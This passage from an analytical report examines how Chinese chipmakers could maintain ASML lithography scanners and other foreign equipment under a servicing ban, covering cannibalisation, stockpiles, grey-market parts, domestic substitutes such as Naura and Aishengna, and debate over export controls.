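Cannibalising a fifth of the fleet for parts keeps the remaining scanners running six months longer. This adds very little output, because 100 scanners running for 18 months provide 150 scanner-years of work and 80 running for two years provide 160. The main benefit is the extra six months, which would be useful if a Chinese replacement for the part was about to become available but of almost no use if it was ten years away.

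Cannibalisation works much better for parts that seldom fail. Suppose a control board fails in one scanner out of 20 each year and the company has no spares. The 20 retired scanners supply 20 boards, most of them as good as new. The remaining 80 scanners need about four a year, so the boards last for five years. Cannibalisation works badly for parts that wear out regularly, so laser components would be among the hardest to replace this way.

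A stockpile lasts only until the first essential part runs out. If the company in the example had 150 spares of one part but only 50 of another that wears out just as fast, it would face a shortage after six months, with 100 of the first part left. To prevent this, a buyer has to know which parts will fail and how often. ASML can estimate that from its machines worldwide, but a Chinese fab has only its own records and whatever other fabs will share, so it is likely to stock too many of some parts and too few of others.

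Sharing spare parts would help, since one company might have a surplus of what another lacked. But a stage or lens from one model may not fit another, and during a shortage companies would be reluctant to give up anything they might need. The Chinese government could press them to pool their stocks, perhaps favouring the fabs that make AI chips.

Some items also deteriorate in storage. Rubber seals harden, certain laser gases react slowly with their containers, and optical parts can pick up contamination unless they stay sealed and dry. 长鑫科技 describes a policy of writing off the full value of limited-life materials once they expire. A fab can replace such items regularly while it has a supplier, but after a ban its reserve would begin to age.

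Chinese fabs also don't seem to have many idle tools to strip for parts. CXMT says that its core equipment has long run at above 85% of capacity, and that it did not dispose of any major machines between 2022 and mid-2025. In its accounts, it assumes that a tool at the end of its life will be worth 5% of its purchase price, partly because second-hand buyers will pay for precision modules and removable parts. After a ban, those modules could be worth far more, particularly if they came from a scanner.

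### Unofficial upgrades

Fabs can also buy genuine or copied parts on the grey market, outside the vendor's authorised channels. ChinaTalk describes unauthorised sellers as rampant in the chip industry and says some work from leaked designs.

The most important evidence that this trade extends to scanners is a December 2025 Financial Times report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. SMIC and other advanced Chinese chipmakers had reportedly spent the previous year improving their immersion scanners, particularly ASML's Twinscan NXT series, with wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems obtained on the secondary market. Some reportedly came from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, fitted and calibrated the parts.

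ASML could still do basic maintenance on these scanners, but export rules let it improve their performance only within narrow limits. The fabs wanted better overlay, stability and speed, so they hired third parties to make the improvements ASML could not.

If the report is accurate, people outside ASML can already do some of the work that should be hardest for them. Fitting a different wafer stage, the part that carries and positions the wafer, means recalibrating much of the machine. Engineers who can do that should also be able to replace a worn stage with an identical one. They must also have had adequate software and measurements, at least for the machines they worked on. This is strong evidence against the idea that a scanner is useless once ASML's staff leave.

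It is much weaker evidence that third parties could maintain 343 scanners. Tom's Hardware gives no number of upgraded machines, overlay results or failure rate. A highly skilled team that takes three months over one upgrade may still be no help to a fab with ten broken scanners. ASML also remained available for ordinary maintenance throughout, so the independent engineers did not have to keep the machines running alone.

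The reliability of repairs matters because a failed one can ruin a whole scanner. A company with 100 scanners that each need two major repairs a year would carry out 200 repairs. If one repair in 100 ruined the machine, the company would lose two scanners in the first year, but if one in ten did, it would lose 20, a fifth of its fleet. The Financial Times report is consistent with either rate.

A ban could also make the parts harder to get. Modules from dismantled scanners become available only when a chipmaker elsewhere retires a machine, and Chinese fabs bought them while ASML was still supplying ordinary replacements. After a ban, many more fabs would compete for the same second-hand stages and lenses. Sellers could charge more and would take a greater legal risk. Enforcement would still be difficult. Tom's Hardware points out that officials already struggle to tell an ordinary replacement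 from an upgrade, especially when a third party does the work. A total ban would make that distinction unnecessary, but it would not bring independent engineers in China under American or Dutch control.

A thinly sourced story that circulated in 2025 suggests weaker local skills. Chinese technicians supposedly took apart an ASML DUV scanner to learn how to copy it, damaged it and had to ask ASML for help. The story deserves much less weight than the Financial Times report. Even if it is true, dismantling a whole scanner to work out its design is different from replacing a known part by a known procedure, and one team's failure does not show what SMIC's best engineers can do. The call to ASML is more worrying for Chinese fabs. A fab that makes a serious mistake can now ask the manufacturer to rescue the machine, but under a ban it would have to repair the damage itself or use the scanner for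 spare parts.

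## Chinese-made parts and tools as substitutes

In a long ban, stockpiles and second-hand modules would run down, and Chinese fabs would come to depend on what Chinese companies can make. Those companies could make parts to keep foreign tools working, or complete tools to replace them. A copied part has to fit a tool whose specifications the copier may never have seen. A replacement tool avoids that problem, but the fab has to retune its process around it.

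### Proving that a substitute works

A fab must qualify a new part or tool before relying on it, which means proving on the fab's own wafers that the substitute performs well enough. To test a new etch-chamber part, engineers would first run blank wafers to see whether the part sheds particles or changes the etching rate. They would then run some product wafers through that chamber and others through an unaltered one, and compare the finished chips. An advanced wafer takes two or three months to pass through a fab, so a subtle fault can stay hidden for that long. Three rounds of adjustment at ten weeks each would take about seven months.

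Trials also reduce a fab's output of working chips. If a line normally gets 80 working chips out of 100 and a new tool cuts that to 70, the fab loses an eighth of its saleable output on those wafers. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC and CXMT both suffered significant yield losses from Chinese equipment but continued their trials. Chinese toolmakers once struggled to find customers willing to run such trials. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, identified that reluctance as a serious handicap, because refining a tool takes years of testing and feedback from buyers.

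An engineer at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the data and settings from their foreign machines so that local toolmakers can tune their own machines. This works best while the foreign machine is in good order. After a ban, the machine would gradually become a less reliable benchmark, so fabs have good reason to qualify substitutes before they need them.

### Lasers and other scanner parts

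The scanner's laser is the most urgent part to replace, since cannibalised machines provide few good spares. The main Chinese candidate is Beijing RSLaser, which shipped China's first high-power excimer laser, the gas-filled type that scanners use, in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). It also has a prototype that produces the required 193-nanometre light and fires 4,000 pulses a second. But RSLaser designed the prototype for 90- and 65-nanometre-class tools, so it is generations behind what a 28-nanometre immersion scanner needs.

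Lasers for immersion scanners typically fire about 6,000 pulses a second. At the same energy per pulse, the Chinese laser would deliver two-thirds as much light, so each exposure would take 1.5 times as long. Suppose exposure takes half the time a wafer spends in the scanner.

- Time per wafer: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 times as long
- Wafers per hour: 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80% of the former rate

A fab cut off from Cymer and Gigaphoton would accept a loss of a fifth. The quality of the light is a harder problem, because a scanner's lens focuses only a very narrow band of wavelengths sharply. If the laser's output is too broad or drifts, the pattern blurs. The scanner's software also adjusts the laser continuously during exposure, so a replacement has to respond exactly as the original did. RSLaser has not publicly demonstrated a laser running in an ASML immersion scanner. It could try the easier task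 of making the parts that wear out inside a Cymer laser, such as electrodes and windows, but there is no public evidence of how well they would work.

Chinese companies have shown even less progress on the rest of the scanner. None has publicly demonstrated a projection lens, wafer stage or alignment sensor that works in one of ASML's immersion machines. The stages and sensors that independent engineers have fitted to older scanners came from the secondary market. Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany has been ASML's only supplier of projection lenses since 1983, but lenses seldom need replacing, so the lack of a Chinese one might not matter for years. Stages would probably cause trouble sooner because they move constantly.

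### What copying recovers

Several executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign tools to take them apart. A team can measure each piece, identify its material and trace its wiring, but it learns much less about how the manufacturer made the piece or how much variation the machine will tolerate. If a bracket is 10.02 millimetres wide, the team cannot tell from one sample whether 10.04 would also work or would misalign the chip's layers. Measuring dozens of samples would help, because the spread in their widths gives a clue to the tolerance.

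China's most ambitious known attempt at copying is an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers built in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen and completed early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The builders used components salvaged from older ASML machines and, according to two of Reuters' sources, restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because its builders could not get optics like those from Zeiss. Beijing wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

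The prototype suggests that experienced people and second-hand parts can get a team as far as a working light source. Gilli and colleagues explain that the remaining work is very difficult because every subsystem produces heat, vibration or contamination that can disrupt the others, and that ASML learned to manage this over decades of testing and failures in production.

Copying a spare part is a smaller version of that problem, because the machine's other components already work together. The copy has to behave like the original, without running hotter or vibrating more. The most relevant part of Reuters' account for a servicing ban may therefore be its description of about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component earns a bonus. This is useful training for repair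 work, although a reassembled module still needs calibration before it can print anything.

### Etching and deposition

Chinese companies can already replace many foreign etch and deposition tools outright. Naura (北方华创) had revenue of RMB 39.35 billion in 2025, up 31.9%, according to 吕 and 汤 (2026), analysts at the broker Huatai. In the first half of 2026, its revenue grew a further 24.9% to RMB 20.16 billion, according to 北方华创's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026). Profit rose only 5%, so its profit margin fell to about 17%, from 20% a year earlier. Equipment for solar cells and batteries made up about 18% of Naura's revenue in 2024, by one industry estimate.

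Naura now sells more chip equipment than KLA and ranks fifth in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. AMEC, a Shanghai company best known for etch tools, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that Naura, AMEC, the deposition specialist Piotech and the cleaning specialist ACM Research will take 25 to 30% of a $28 billion Chinese market in 2026. Excluding lithography and measurement tools, the Chinese share could approach 40%.

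The four companies' expected share is worth $7 billion to $8.4 billion. Applied Materials alone took in $8.53 billion from China in its 2025 financial year. The years differ and Applied's figure may include some services, but the comparison gives an idea of how much foreign equipment the Chinese companies would have to replace. Naura already has orders into 2027, so a fab that ordered urgently after a ban might have to wait.

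Figures for the share of Chinese tools vary, partly because they measure different things. China's semiconductor industry association puts it at 35% of fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. TrendForce cites a Chinese media estimate that domestic equipment typically makes up 15 to 30% across the country's fabs. Both could be right if the second figure counts tools that fabs already own. For example, a fab might spend the same amount on equipment every year for eight years, with 10% going to Chinese tools in each of the first five years and 18%, 27% and 35% in the last three. Chinese tools would then make up about 16% of its spending over the whole period.

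- Chinese share of everything bought: (5 × 10 + 18 + 27 + 35) ÷ 8 = 16%

A servicing ban would affect the other 84%. Fabs would therefore manage less well without foreign vendors in the next few years than the fast growth in sales of Chinese tools suggests.

Government rules push up the share of Chinese-made tools. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were telling chipmakers to prove that at least half the equipment for any new capacity would be Chinese. The rule is unpublished, and Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* notes that officials grant waivers to advanced fabs. The waivers suggest that Chinese tools can't yet meet all the requirements of these fabs, which are the ones Washington most wants to restrict.

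Foreign chipmakers in China may also be preparing for a servicing ban. Three people told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had been evaluating AMEC's etch tools for about two years, for possible use in their Chinese plants. The sources said both companies feared that American restrictions might extend to the repair and servicing of tools they already had, and wanted a Chinese supplier in reserve to maintain and upgrade existing lines. Samsung said it had not tested AMEC equipment for its China factory or considered doing so, and SK Hynix said it had not tested the tools for use in China. Because the sources are anonymous and both companies deny their account, the reported trials are weak evidence of AMEC's quality. YMTC's use of AMEC tools in production is better evidence.

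Chinese substitutes are weakest in measurement tools. Chinese companies supplied only 25% of the measurement tools that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, compared with over 40% for etching and deposition, and they still trail foreign rivals in some inspection systems. This slows every other kind of substitution, since a fab needs trustworthy measurements to tell whether a new chamber part or etch tool is working. Restricted fabs have had four years to learn to maintain KLA's machines themselves. A wider ban would also end vendor support for Japanese and Dutch measurement tools.

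### Chinese scanners

The oldest Chinese scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has worked on this problem since 2002. Its most advanced listed machine, the SSA600, is a 90-nanometre scanner that uses no water layer. Tom's Hardware says it was in mass production in May 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that SMEE built a prototype in 2011 and has made no commercial sales since. One toolmaker's executive told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in a customer's fab. SMEE may well be able to build the SSA600 in some quantity, but fabs do not seem to want it.

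The SSA800, SMEE's planned 28-nanometre immersion scanner, is even more doubtful. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced that the machine existed, then deleted the post. Two years later SMEE won a government contract for a machine with "800" in its model number, which revived rumours about the SSA800. That machine turned out to be a less advanced type, with a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres, compared with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres for ASML's best immersion scanners.

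A younger company, Yuliangsheng, has made faster progress. It is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025). The machine should make 28-nanometre chips directly and might reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. The Financial Times compared it to an ASML model from 2008.

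In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The next day, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, citing one anonymous source. State investors set up Aishengna in 2023 with RMB 7 billion, and it has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

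"Mass production" overstates the status of five machines that the source itself says need more testing. It is also unclear when they arrived. Potkin wrote on 28 July that deliveries were still to come, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported two days later that Aishengna had delivered the first five. Tom's Hardware found no published figures for their speed or overlay, and Chiu judged in October that Chinese immersion scanners were not ready for production.

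Even if Aishengna meets its targets, it will have made 25 machines by the end of 2027, compared with the 90 foreign ones that China bought in 2024. That is about 7% of the estimated Chinese fleet of 343. In the earlier example, a fall in uptime from 90% to 75% was equivalent to losing 57 scanners. If Aishengna kept making 20 a year after 2027, it could fill that gap as follows.

- Machines as productive as ASML's: (57 − 25) ÷ 20 = 1.6 years, or the second half of 2029
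- Machines half as productive: (114 − 25) ÷ 20 = 4.5 years, or the middle of 2032

Aishengna would presumably try to increase production, so the actual dates may be earlier. The dates also depend on the machines being accurate enough to use. A fab could use even mediocre Chinese scanners for the less demanding layers and save its ASML scanners for the critical ones. But two makes of scanner distort the pattern in slightly different ways, so the fab would have to match them carefully to keep the layers well aligned.

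Components could be a worse constraint. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts for Chinese scanners still come from Japan and that supplier delays have limited output in 2026. An earlier article there said that nobody knew what Japanese equipment, if any, the scanners contained. The MATCH Act as introduced covers parts for Chinese toolmakers' plants, so if the scanners do rely on Japanese parts, the law would make them harder to build while creating urgent demand for them.

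Forecasts for Chinese scanners range from a few years to more than a decade. The UBS analysts expect high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years. The AI Futures Project uses a higher standard, forecasting when Chinese scanners will make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale. It treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to build a scanner capable of 7 nanometres, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production three years later. Adding eight or eleven years to 2025 gives 2033 or 2036. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took, widens the range to 2032–2038.

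The forecast's only precedent is ASML. Chinese engineers can copy solutions that ASML had to invent, but ASML could buy lenses and lasers from the best suppliers in the world. The forecast is for a scanner good enough for normal commercial use, and a fab that had lost ASML's support might accept a much worse one.

### Would a ban speed up substitution?

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese toolmakers customers they could not otherwise win. *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* quotes the researcher Sanne van der Lugt as saying that the controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". A fab that can buy and maintain an ASML scanner has little commercial reason to choose a slower, less accurate Chinese one. If ASML stopped providing support, the Chinese scanner might be the only one its maker would still repair.

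The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published both sides of this argument. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls' main effect has been to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment. Gregory Allen disagrees in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He notes that Beijing was already aiming in 2015 to make immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. He adds that toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, and that China came to dominate solar manufacturing without any comparable restrictions. He argues that no change in Western policy would persuade Beijing to give up.

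Allen is convincing about the government's intentions, but those intentions do not determine how fast fabs will adopt Chinese tools. When he wrote in late 2024, the latest estimates put Chinese tools' share of equipment purchases at 9.6% or 15% in 2023. The industry association's figure for 2025 is 35%. The sources may count differently, and the rise also reflects government pressure, but the increase is large enough to suggest that fabs had been holding back from buying Chinese tools.

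A ban would give Chinese scanner makers time on production lines with engineers who need the machines to work, which they have lacked most. But it would also cut off foreign components and occupy many of those engineers with repairs to ASML scanners. In etching, where Chinese tools are already good enough for much of the work, the extra demand would probably help Chinese toolmakers more than the disruption would hurt them. In lithography, the disruption could outweigh the extra demand for several years, particularly if Aishengna does depend on Japanese parts.

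Some of the acceleration can happen without a ban. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to YMTC, the company assigned more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers' to replacing American technology. If Reuters' sources are right, Samsung and SK Hynix began testing AMEC's tools because they feared restrictions that Washington had not yet imposed. Chinese fabs have known about the MATCH Act since April 2026, so they have reason to qualify Chinese substitutes now, whether or not it becomes law.
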